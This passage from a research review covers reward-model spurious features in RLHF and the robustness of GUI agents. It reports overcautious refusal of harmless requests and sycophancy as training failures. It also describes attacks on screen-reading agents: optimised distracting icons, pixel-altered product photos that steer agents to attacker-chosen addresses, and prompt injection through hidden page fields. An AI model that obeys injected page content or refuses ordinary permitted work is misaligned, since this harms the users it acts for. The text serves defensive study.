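The definition of substitution is also broad, because it counts any change in an untargeted spurious feature, including a decrease. In the proof's examples of substitution, the second spurious feature decreases when the developer removes the first.

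Benchmarks that only check how a reward model ranks answers also fail to detect changes in the scale of its rewards. Halving every score leaves all rankings intact, but the policy trains as if the KL penalty coefficient β had doubled and stays closer to the reference policy. A correction that changes the scale of the rewards can therefore change the policy without changing the reward model's benchmark score.

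Lamparth and colleagues also prove that measuring the policies trained with and without the correction is enough to identify the outcome. This result follows almost directly from their definitions, and applying it requires both the true reward and a list of the spurious features.

### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

To test for substitution in training, Lamparth and colleagues used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model already tuned to follow instructions. They trained it for 600 steps with GRPO, an algorithm that samples several answers to each prompt, here four, and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The reward was the reward model's score minus a length penalty:

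$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{n(y)}{100}$$

where *n* is the number of tokens. With λ = 8, an answer gains four points by being 50 tokens shorter. The table shows averages over four runs for each value of λ.

| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy, multiple choice (MMLU) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
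| Accuracy, open trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer carries more confidence than a wrong one | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Correct answers dropped after the user objects | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, and multiple-choice accuracy did not fall. A developer who checked only these two measures would have approved the policy. But with λ = 8, the policy got far more trivia questions wrong while expressing more confidence in its answers.

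The experiment separates the effect of the penalty from that of the other training. All runs started from the same fine-tuned model, and reinforcement learning without the penalty barely changed accuracy or confidence.

The evidence that optimisation moved to confidence is weaker. The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew by 0.19, from 0.24 to 0.43, but only 0.04 of this came from higher confidence and the rest came from lower accuracy. The researchers did not test whether the reward model's preference for confident answers caused the change. The penalty may instead have removed detail that the model needed to answer correctly, which would be an overcorrection rather than a substitution.

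The strongest penalty also made answers 22 tokens shorter than before training. With λ = 4, answers were about as long as at the start, and trivia accuracy was 0.52 (95 per cent interval 0.47 to 0.57). Four runs are too few to tell whether this milder penalty reduced accuracy. The size of the accuracy loss with λ = 8 is also uncertain, since the interval for accuracy runs from 0.29 to 0.52.

In the GRPO runs, the length penalty did not significantly change how often the policy dropped correct answers under pressure, although a correlation between shorter replies and sycophancy suggested that it might. Lamparth and colleagues found this correlation in 14,375 replies from eight models to Reddit posts by people whom other users had judged to be at fault. Replies that endorsed the poster were on average 124.5 characters shorter than other replies, after controlling for the model and the post.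 A correlation between two features does not establish that suppressing one will increase the other.

This is the most direct test so far of screening a reward for one feature at a time. It shows that screening can cause harm the usual checks miss, but it used only one language model, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

### Two published corrections for length

Lamparth and colleagues also retested two published corrections with five reward models. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with a small language model and selected the answer that each reward model scored highest. This procedure, called best-of-N selection, optimises against the reward without training a policy.

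One correction, from Zeyu Huang and colleagues, fits a smooth curve to reward against length over all answers and subtracts it from the reward. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, this cut the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But selecting an answer involves comparing only answers to the same prompt, and among those the average strength rose from 0.103 to 0.116.

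Suppose one prompt has answers of 100 and 120 words that both receive a reward of 1, and another has answers of 300 and 320 words that both receive a reward of 3. Across all four answers, reward rises by about 0.01 per word, although length makes no difference within either prompt. Subtracting 0.01 per word removes the overall trend, but the longer answer to each prompt then receives 0.2 less reward than the shorter one.

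The other correction, which Fein, Lamparth and others had developed earlier, finds and removes a direction in the reward model's internal activations that represents length. The table compares both corrections with the uncorrected reward model. Win rates are from AlpacaEval and are adjusted for length, so a rate above 50 per cent means the correction helped. Accuracy is measured on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

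| Reward model | Win rate, direction removed | Win rate, curve subtracted | Accuracy: uncorrected / direction removed / curve subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 54.4% | 50.4% | 32.8 / 36.4 / 32.3% |
| Allen, Llama 8B | 46.2% | 48.7% | 71.5 / 71.3 / 67.9% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 51.5% | 50.1% | 68.3 / 68.5 / 68.3% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 51.7% | 48.2% | 71.9 / 71.9 / 71.3% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 51.8% | 51.2% | 65.8 / 65.7 / 66.2% |

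Removing the direction improved the win rate for four of the five reward models, so correcting a single feature can work. Subtracting the curve helped two models and harmed two, although most of these differences are small, and the researchers used the method at its basic setting without tuning it for each reward model. These results show that a correction can pass its own test and still make the selected answers worse. The researchers measured no feature other than length, so the results cannot show whether selection moved to another feature.

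Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 works on correcting such biases and found none that reported enough to rule out substitution. Five, including the two retested here, showed a loss of quality in at least one setting. Twelve reported better policies but did not measure the necessary range of other features, and the evidence from the remaining thirteen was inconclusive.

They advise training or selecting with the corrected reward, starting from at least two different reference policies, and measuring length, confidence and sycophancy in the resulting answers. Even then, a developer can rule out substitution only among the features measured. A separate audit of the reward model from the GRPO experiment tested 17 candidate features and found ten that the reward model favoured and a stronger model disfavoured. These included invented supporting details and triple spaces between words, which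 few developers would think to measure.

### Separating useful from spurious information

Some defences try to separate useful from spurious information without a list of spurious features. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, propose CausalRM. It takes the language model's internal summary of a prompt and answer, *h*, and encodes it in two parts. The score depends only on the causal part, *z*ᶜ. The non-causal part, *z*ⁿᶜ, is meant to hold everything irrelevant to preference. Training minimises

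$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pref}} + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}^{c}_{\mathrm{KL}} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rec}} + \lambda_3 \mathcal{L}^{nc}_{\mathrm{KL}} - \lambda_4 \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}}$$

The first term is the usual preference loss, computed from *z*ᶜ alone. The two KL terms penalise information stored in each part, and the reconstruction term penalises failure to recover *h* from the two parts together. For the last term, an additional small network predicts people's choices from *z*ⁿᶜ. That network is trained to reduce its error $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}}$, while the encoder is trained to increase it, which removes information about preference from *z*ⁿᶜ.

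Yang and colleagues trained reward models for mathematics and dialogue, then used PPO to train policies of about seven billion parameters against them. They report more accurate reward models and better policies than earlier methods produced, and reward scores that depended less on length and sycophancy. They tested these two features because both were already known to cause problems, so the tests do not rule out that the reward models came to depend on some other feature instead.

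The term "causal" is also too strong for what the training objective can achieve. The data contain only people's choices, so if people choose longer answers, length predicts the label. The preference loss then favours keeping length in *z*ᶜ, and the additional network penalises moving it to *z*ⁿᶜ. The penalty on information in *z*ᶜ can still keep length out of the score. A cue that matches 57.1 per cent of choices, used alone, lowers the preference loss only from 0.693 to 0.683. If the penalty for storing it exceeds 0.01, the encoder does better without it. But the same penalty would also lead the encoder to discard a genuine sign of quality that predicts choices equally weakly.

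*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) instead proves when the data are sufficient to recover the useful factors. One theorem covers the case where the developer can measure the spurious feature, such as length. It assumes that the probability of any event involving the spurious factors changes with length. The developer can then recover all the information that is independent of length. If complete answers tend to be longer, however, this may exclude information about completeness.

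Another theorem does not require anyone to name the spurious feature. It uses several labellers and assumes that each one's reward is a linear function of only some of the hidden factors. If one labeller rewards correctness and length, and another rewards correctness and flattery, the method keeps only correctness, the factor they share. The labellers play a similar role to the training environments in Krueger and colleagues' method, where differences between environments expose the unstable feature.

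The guarantee holds only if every labeller uses all the useful factors and no spurious factor is shared by all labellers. The first condition fails if even one labeller ignores a useful factor such as factual accuracy. The second is doubtful for length, because labellers in many projects have favoured longer answers. If all labellers do so, the method cannot distinguish length from a useful factor.

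Ng and colleagues report that their method reduced spurious correlations in synthetic and text data. But they developed and tested it for known spurious features, so these experiments do not test the more ambitious theorem. Lamparth and colleagues describe the experiments as small or synthetic and say the method's effect on policies is undetermined.

### Refusing harmless requests

A policy can also become overcautious. When Miao and colleagues retested a length penalty with PPO on three other language models, they found that the policies' quality still declined late in training, and they identified overcautious refusal as the remaining problem. They gave examples of these refusals but did not measure whether the penalty had made them more common.

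Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, but the model may learn to refuse whenever it meets a word that is common in such requests. This overcaution comes from a spurious cue in the training data, whereas the overcaution of worst-case training comes from assuming that an adversary is always present.

*DeShortcut-Align* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) identifies two kinds of shortcut in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Lexical shortcuts are words such as "exploit" or "vulnerability", which appear in many harmful requests but also in ordinary questions about computer security. Formatting shortcuts are chat templates, the fixed markers that software puts around a request to show who is speaking.

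Removing the template while leaving the request unchanged exposed the formatting shortcut. Without the template, safety-trained models resisted fewer harmful requests on every safety benchmark tested. Safety training can therefore make a model refuse a harmless request because it contains a certain word and answer a harmful one because the usual template is missing.

Liu and colleagues also tracked these shortcuts during reinforcement learning. In the first 40 steps, reward rose quickly, refusals of harmless requests increased, and the gap between performance with and without the template widened. Between steps 40 and 100, the gap narrowed but these refusals kept increasing, which suggests that the model was relying less on the template and more on particular words. After about 100 steps, the reward was close to its maximum of 1 and learning almost stopped.

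With GRPO, learning stops at this point because every answer in a group earns 1, so none is above average and none is reinforced. The policy may still refuse harmless requests, but these mistakes hardly reduce the reward if few training prompts combine a suspicious word with a harmless purpose. The explanation of the earlier phases is less certain because it relies on measures that rose and fell together during training.

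Their remedy, also called DeShortcut-Align, begins by finding the words that most affect refusals. It takes a harmful request *X* that the model correctly refuses, masks one token *x*ᵢ to get *X*⁽ⁱ⁾, and measures the change in the probability of the refusal's tokens *y*_t:

$$\mathrm{TSS}(x_i) = \left|\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{t \in A}\Big(\log \pi(y_t \mid X^{(i)}, y_{<t}) - \log \pi(y_t \mid X, y_{<t})\Big)\right|$$

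Here *A* is the set of positions in the final answer, and *y*_{<t} is the text before position *t*, including the model's original reasoning, which stays fixed. If the average log probability falls from −0.2 to −1.4 when "exploit" is masked, the word's score is 1.2. The method averages this score over versions of the request that contain all, part or none of the template.

A high-scoring word is not necessarily spurious, since it may be what makes the request harmful. To address this, GPT-4o next writes harmless requests that contain the high-scoring words, such as a question about how to fix a vulnerability before anyone can exploit it, and DeepSeek-R1 writes helpful answers. These examples are added to the training data, and refusing such a request during reinforcement learning lowers the model's reward.

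For the formatting shortcut, the method blocks the model's attention to the template, which gives a version of the input, *X*_cf, without the usual markers. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to give the same safe answer *y* with and without them:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}} = -\log \pi(y \mid X) - \alpha \log \pi(y \mid X_{\mathrm{cf}})$$

In reinforcement learning, the policy writes its own answer to the normal input. If a safety check approves it, an extra loss makes the same answer more likely without the template. A cap keeps this loss from outweighing the reward signal.

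Liu and colleagues report that their method reduced refusals of harmless requests by more than 58 per cent in models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. If this is a relative reduction, a model that refused 30 in 100 harmless requests would refuse fewer than 13. The method also reduced the loss of safety that occurs without a template by up to 72 per cent and preserved general reasoning better than standard safety training did.

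The 58 per cent figure does not show how much each stage contributed, because the method changes both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The three training phases apply only to reinforcement learning. The researchers suggest that supervised fine-tuning favours the same shortcuts because they are easy to learn, but their main support is a simplified theoretical model.

DeShortcut-Align is a form of feature-level screening because it targets particular words and a known template. It finds the words automatically and leaves them in the input, so the model can still use them when they matter. The model could substitute another shortcut. For example, once the word "exploit" no longer triggers a refusal, the model might start to refuse whole topics or a certain tone. A developer could check for this with harmless requests that contain none of the targeted words.

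### An account based on attention

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Over-Refusal via Dynamic Semantic Routing Calibration*, looked inside the network for the reason models refuse harmless requests containing alarming words. A language model's attention heads give more weight to some earlier tokens than to others. In the request "How to kill a background process", the noun "process" shows that the request is harmless. The researchers measured how much attention the last token of a prompt gave to such nouns, because the model's first output word depends directly on that token and often determines whether the model refuses. In most layers, the nouns received less attention in harmless requests with alarming words than in ordinary or harmful requests.

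Increasing attention to nouns did not solve the problem, so too little attention cannot be the whole explanation. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for attention heads that might link a harmless noun to refusal. They compared pairs of requests, one harmless and one harmful, that differed only in the noun, and selected the heads that paid much more attention to the harmless noun.

The method, SRC, leaves the network's weights unchanged. Just before the model begins its answer, SRC checks whether the model's internal state resembles a refusal more than the request. If so, it weakens the output of the selected heads. To preserve safety, it then combines predictions from two versions of the computation as the model writes the rest of the answer.

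The table compares SRC with STL, an earlier method that fine-tunes a model on safety examples. XSTest and OR-Bench test for excessive refusal, and the safety score covers harmful requests. Higher scores are better throughout.

| Model | XSTest, STL / SRC | OR-Bench, STL / SRC | Safety, STL / SRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.73 / 0.83 | 0.72 / 0.87 | 0.72 / 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.66 / 0.92 | 0.34 / 0.87 | 0.95 / 0.92 |
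| Llama-3-8B | 0.79 / 0.99 | 0.59 / 0.86 | 0.93 / 0.90 |

SRC greatly reduced unnecessary refusals, but the two larger models scored slightly lower on safety with SRC than with STL. On a set of hard science questions, the Llama model scored 0.50 with SRC and 0.56 with STL. DCR, a newer method that does require training, beat SRC on XSTest for the smallest model, scoring 0.98 to SRC's 0.83.

The attention measurements alone are weak evidence of a cause, as the importance maps for the Pong agents showed. Refusals fell when SRC weakened the selected heads, which is stronger evidence. But SRC also changes how the model combines its predictions, so the benchmark scores do not isolate the effect of the heads.

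Wang and colleagues attribute the shortcut to supervised fine-tuning on data in which words such as "kill" mostly occur in requests that the model should refuse. But they analysed attention only after training, so they cannot separate the effects of supervised fine-tuning from those of reinforcement learning. Measuring the same attention heads before and after each stage would show when models begin to associate harmless nouns with refusal.

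## Agents that read screens and web pages: tests and deployment reports

Language models now also act as agents that operate computers, reading the screen and using the mouse and keyboard for tasks such as booking a table or comparing prices. Much of what an agent reads comes from strangers, such as sellers, advertisers and commenters, so a misleading feature can reach it without anyone breaking into its computer. One wrong action can spend money or give away personal data.

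### What the agent sees and how it learns

*Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents that work through a graphical user interface (GUI). The state includes everything in the computer, such as files, memory and network connections, but the agent sees only part of it. The agent may observe a screenshot, the text and code of a web page, or the accessibility tree, a structured list of buttons, fields and labels that screen readers for blind people also use. The agent then clicks at a point, types or scrolls. One screen rarely shows everything that matters, so the policy also uses earlier observations and actions.

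Developers usually begin training these agents with supervised fine-tuning on recorded demonstrations. Small errors add up, because a wrong click can lead to a screen that no demonstration contains. Hu and colleagues report that tasks usually take 50 to 200 steps. Even if each step independently succeeds 99 per cent of the time, the agent completes 61 per cent of 50-step tasks and 13 per cent of 200-step tasks.

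Reinforcement learning then trains the agent on results. The reward is usually 1 if the agent finishes the task and 0 otherwise. For a single click, it is usually 1 if the click lands inside the target. Online methods let the agent act in live software, where a mistake may delete a file or buy something. Offline methods are safer because they learn from recordings. The survey also counts direct preference optimisation (DPO) as offline reinforcement learning. DPO trains the model to prefer successful attempts over failed ones, without a separate reward model.

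If no training page contains a deceptive button, an agent that clicks whatever looks most like its target gets as much reward as one that checks what a button does before clicking it.

### Clutter and deliberate placement

Ordinary pages can mislead an agent through natural distribution shifts such as adverts, surveys and notifications. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a collection of test cases for agents built on general language models, includes these among the situations that lead to actions inconsistent with the task or the screen's contents.

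Yang, Jin and colleagues compared such clutter with deliberate manipulation in *Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?* (April 2026). They tested 19 models from 8 families, using 885 screenshots from phones, desktops and websites, to which they added ordinary icons that contained no harmful content and did not hide the correct target. In one condition, the icons and their positions were random. In the other, a language model proposed them, and a search built on whichever version misled the agent most, with up to 15 tries per screenshot. The table gives the share of screenshots on which at least one try made the agent miss its target.

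| Model | Random icons | Optimised icons | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.2% | 22.2% | 6.9 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 7.6% | 29.0% | 3.8 |
| UI-Venus-1.5-8B | 8.9% | 31.0% | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 8.4% | 31.7% | 3.8 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 7.6% | 33.0% | 4.4 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 23.4% | 51.7% | 2.2 |

On the most robust models, optimised placement was about 3.5 to 6.9 times as effective as random placement. The ratios are approximate because random placement stopped at 15 icons in total, while each optimised try could add as many as three.

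By placing icons deliberately, an attacker could also draw the agent's clicks to a chosen spot. After a first success, Yang and colleagues kept testing the same screenshot on two of the models. The agents clicked one of the optimised icons in 15 to 23 per cent of the later tries. Random icons also made the agents miss their target, but the agents clicked one of those icons in less than 1 per cent of tries.

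The icons worked almost equally well whichever model they were optimised against, so an attacker needs no access to the agent under attack. But the test covered only single clicks on still images, and an agent in use might notice that it had opened the wrong menu and go back. The 22 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 counts any success in 15 tries. After the first three tries, the figure was 7 per cent.

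Hu and colleagues report that UI-TARS-1.5, an open agent from ByteDance, was trained with reinforcement learning after supervised training. They also report that reinforcement learning from human feedback was used for Claude's computer use. The training of the other models in the table is best treated as unknown, so one cannot tell from the results whether reinforcement learning makes an agent easier or harder to distract.

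### An altered picture on a changing page

A malicious seller controls one product photo but not the page around it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Environmental Injection Attacks against GUI Agents in Realistic Dynamic Environments*, tested whether an altered picture still misdirects an agent when the picture's position and surroundings change between visits. They simulated six shopping, social media and music sites with real content in varying arrangements. Their attack, Chameleon, optimises small pixel changes to the picture over many such pages so that the agent opens a web address the attacker chose. They tested it on 1,200 new screenshots per site and counted a success only if the agent gave exactly the intended command.

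| Agent | Reinforcement learning | Best older attack | Chameleon |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-7B-DPO | Offline, by DPO | 5.8% | 26.2% |
| OS-Atlas-Base-7B | None described | 6.8% | 32.6% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | None described | 8.6% | 16.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | None described | 11.1% | 50.1% |

The older attacks assume a nearly fixed page, and they mostly failed when the page changed. Distribution shift can therefore hurt the attacker as well as the agent, at least until the attacker trains for it.

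UI-TARS-7B-DPO and OS-Atlas were both built on Qwen2-VL-7B, and both were more vulnerable than that base model. Training for screen tasks may have made them more responsive to page content, but two models are too few to establish this. The result doesn't suggest that preference training protected UI-TARS.

Unlike the optimised icons, Chameleon needs access to the model's weights. Its pictures transferred to some extent among the three related models, but never between them and LLaVA. Nearly all the tests used single screenshots. In one laboratory demonstration, UI-TARS-7B-DPO controlled a browser on an isolated network with a copy of a music site, and opened a promotional site instead of the playlist it was meant to find.

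Zhang and colleagues also tried three defences. A warning in the prompt barely helped, lowering the attack's success rate against LLaVA from 60.75 to 60.21 per cent on one site. A second language model that compared each action with the user's request lowered the rate against OS-Atlas from 43.75 to 36.42 per cent on another site, but it also blocked harmless actions and delayed every step.

Adding random noise to every uploaded picture worked much better, reducing the attack's success rate from 60.75 to 11.84 per cent for LLaVA and from 26.42 to 1.09 per cent for OS-Atlas. The noise also visibly damaged the pictures, which matters on a site for photographs or art. The attacker in these tests did not prepare for the noise, so the reductions may be smaller against adaptive attacks like those that defeated defences for game agents.

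### Interruptions on a phone

*GhostEI-Bench* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on simulated Android phones with 14 apps and changed the screen while the agents were working. In 75 of the 110 cases, a deceptive window or text message appeared at a set point in the task. Another 11 cases placed sensitive information where the agent might mishandle it. The remaining 24 were harmful requests from the user, so the totals do not measure screen manipulation alone.

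A language model judged the outcomes. If *F* attacks succeed fully, *P* succeed partly and *B* of *N* cases fail for ordinary reasons, the vulnerability rate is

$$\mathrm{VR} = \frac{F+P}{N-B}$$

The attack success rate was 36/64 (56 per cent) for an older UI-TARS agent with only supervised training and 39/83 (47 per cent) for UI-TARS-1.5-7B. The newer agent got stuck less often, which increased the denominator and lowered the rate despite three more successful attacks. Chen and colleagues discuss both agents as products of supervised fine-tuning, but Hu and colleagues list the newer one as trained with reinforcement learning.

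The other models were general-purpose, and Chen and colleagues describe no reinforcement learning on screen tasks for them. GPT-5 had the lowest vulnerability rate, 16 per cent, and completed the most tasks, 62 of 110, so caution was not the only way for a model to be robust.

Extra deliberation had mixed effects. When a version of GPT-5 reviewed its own steps, its vulnerability rate fell from 42 to 35 per cent and its completed tasks rose from 50 to 52, but its ordinary failures also rose from 26 to 32. Explicit reasoning reduced successful attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro from 36 to 30, but it also reduced completed tasks from 55 to 45. The model's vulnerability rate stayed at 40 per cent, so the drop in successful attacks only reflected that it got less done.

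### Strengthening the middle layers

A defence can also change the model's internal computation. Yan, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *LaSM*, found that the network's attention to a pop-up's close button differed between right and wrong answers. Their method multiplies the weights in some layers by a constant slightly above 1, without further training. It chooses the layers by starting with all of them and narrowing the range as long as the model closes more pop-ups. For Qwen2-VL-7B, it selected layers 7 to 18 and a factor of 1.1.

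On 2,400 screenshots with pop-ups, this model closed 18.9 per cent of the pop-ups unrelated to the user's request and 14.8 per cent of those that echoed it. With LaSM, it closed 66.4 and 68.3 per cent. Scaling only the attention weights or only the other weights in these layers gave worse results than using no defence.

Yan and colleagues describe no reinforcement learning for most of these models, but Hu and colleagues list two of them, GELab-Zero-4B and MAI-UI-8B, as trained with it. On a separate set of pop-ups, LaSM raised GELab-Zero's success rate from 1.9 to 34.6 per cent and MAI-UI's from 15.2 to 29.9 per cent. Qwen2-VL-7B gained more, rising from 8.1 to 84.8 per cent. GELab-Zero and MAI-UI also build on a newer base model, so reinforcement learning may not explain their smaller gains.

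Closing the pop-up was always correct in these tests, so they favour any change that makes a model more likely to close things. Even without LaSM, a prompt telling Qwen2-VL-7B to close the page if nothing was useful succeeded in more than 92 per cent of cases. Yan and colleagues report that this prompt became much less reliable on screens that also contained useful buttons.

Tests on whole tasks give a better idea of LaSM's trade-offs. Yan and colleagues took 224 phone tasks, with 687 steps in total, that the agent OS-Atlas-Pro-7B had completed without error, and added one pop-up to each. LaSM raised the number of completed tasks from 42 to 68, while the share of correct steps fell from 80.0 to 78.7 per cent, a drop they call negligible.

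That average combines ordinary steps with pop-ups, so the gain on pop-ups hides a loss on ordinary steps. With LaSM, the agent got about 717 of the 911 steps right, including about 94 in which it closed a pop-up. It therefore got about 623 of the 687 ordinary steps right, or 91 per cent, whereas the unprotected agent got practically all of them right. The agent completed only 68, or 72 per cent, of the 94 tasks in which it closed the pop-up.

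If LaSM also completed 72 per cent of these tasks when no pop-up appeared, it would raise the overall completion rate only when more than about 70 per cent of tasks contained a pop-up. This estimate understates LaSM's value because the selection excluded every task that the original agent failed, including any that LaSM might have completed. The estimate also treats a task that ends in fraud as no worse than one that simply fails.

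Some pop-ups are legitimate, such as login windows and requests to save a file, and an agent that closed all of them would often be useless. LaSM does not try to distinguish harmless from malicious pop-ups. Yan and colleagues say the agent still handled legitimate dialogs correctly, but they give no separate figure for these cases.

### A second view of the page

An agent could check for manipulated images by comparing the screenshot with the accessibility tree, a text description of the page's elements. Altering the pixels of a product photo does not change the page's text, so if the photo made the agent try to leave the site, nothing in the tree would support that action. Yang and colleagues propose checks of this kind but do not test them.

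Attackers can also target the page's text. Zhang and colleagues cite an attack that works through the accessibility tree. In August 2025, Anthropic described browser attacks that used invisible form fields, web addresses and tab titles, which a person looking at the page could easily miss. A second source of input helps only if the attacker cannot alter both sources and the agent acts sensibly when they disagree. The TurtleBot3 robot, for example, acted on the patch in its camera image even though its distance readings were accurate.

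None of these studies measured the drawbacks of such a comparison on ordinary tasks. Page text can be long and take a lot of computation to process. The two sources may also differ for harmless reasons, for instance when a shop puts its prices inside pictures, and a strict check would then stop the agent needlessly.

### Anthropic's tests of its browser agent

Anthropic has published repeated measurements of prompt injection against Claude in Chrome, an extension that lets its Claude models operate a browser. In prompt injection, an attacker uses text or other content on a page to give the agent new instructions. In the August 2025 pilot, attacks succeeded in 23.6 per cent of tests in which the agent worked without asking for approval, and in 11.2 per cent after Anthropic added safeguards. On four types of browser-specific attack, the rate fell from 35.7 per cent to zero.

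Willison (2025), a software developer who follows such attacks, called 11.2 per cent "a catastrophic failure rate", but noted that Anthropic did not recommend letting the extension act without approval. The figure therefore does not describe the extension's default use.

In a November 2025 report on Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic says that it uses reinforcement learning on simulated web content with embedded attacks and rewards the model for recognising and refusing them. It reports an attack success rate of 1 per cent, which it calls a "meaningful risk". Since Anthropic also added other safeguards, the figures do not isolate the effect of this training, and they do not show how it affects performance on ordinary pages. An agent trained this way might learn to treat any page that contains commands as an attack, much as language models refuse harmless requests that contain alarming words.

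Later attack success rates are lower still. A 2026 support page gives a rate of less than 0.08 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 against a combination of attacks known to work. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reported that no attack from an evaluation first developed for the pilot succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, even without additional classifiers.

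These numbers do not form a single trend because the models, safeguards and attacks changed between tests. The zero success rate comes from an evaluation about a year old, and an attacker can design new attacks for the current model. If that evaluation consisted of the pilot's 123 cases, each tried once, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.4 per cent.

All these percentages come from a company's tests of its own product, not from observations of users. As with planted triggers, the risk in use also depends on how often agents meet attacks, which the percentages do not measure. If each attack had a 0.08 per cent chance of success and an agent met 1,000 independent attacks, the probability that at least one would succeed is 55 per cent. A field report would need to include how many attacks agents encountered, how many succeeded, what harm resulted, and how many harmless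 tasks the safeguards interrupted.

### Permission limits and needless stops

Limits on the agent's actions can reduce harm even if neither the agent nor a detector identifies the manipulation. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that users in the 2025 pilot could grant or withdraw access to individual sites, and that the extension prompted them before publishing, making a purchase or sharing personal data. Anthropic also blocked certain categories of site, including financial services, according to eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot*. With these limits, a manipulated product photo might still lead the agent to the wrong item, but the user would have to approve the purchase.

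A limit on an agent's actions protects only against the actions it covers. A limit on high-risk actions would not stop most of the wrong clicks in Yang and colleagues' tests, since clicking an icon is not normally high-risk. Blocking financial sites also prevents the agent from doing any harmless task on a bank's website.

Asking the user to confirm actions takes time, and a user who sees many requests may start to approve them without reading. Needless stops add up over a long task, as a detector's false alarms do. The published attack success rates do not account for these drawbacks.

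By 2026, Anthropic had made automatic approval the default in the side panel of Cowork, its agent for office work. An automated check allows actions that seem low-risk and blocks those that look unsafe. This should interrupt users less often than asking them to approve each action. But the check also has access to the latest screenshot, so a manipulated page could mislead both the check and the agent.
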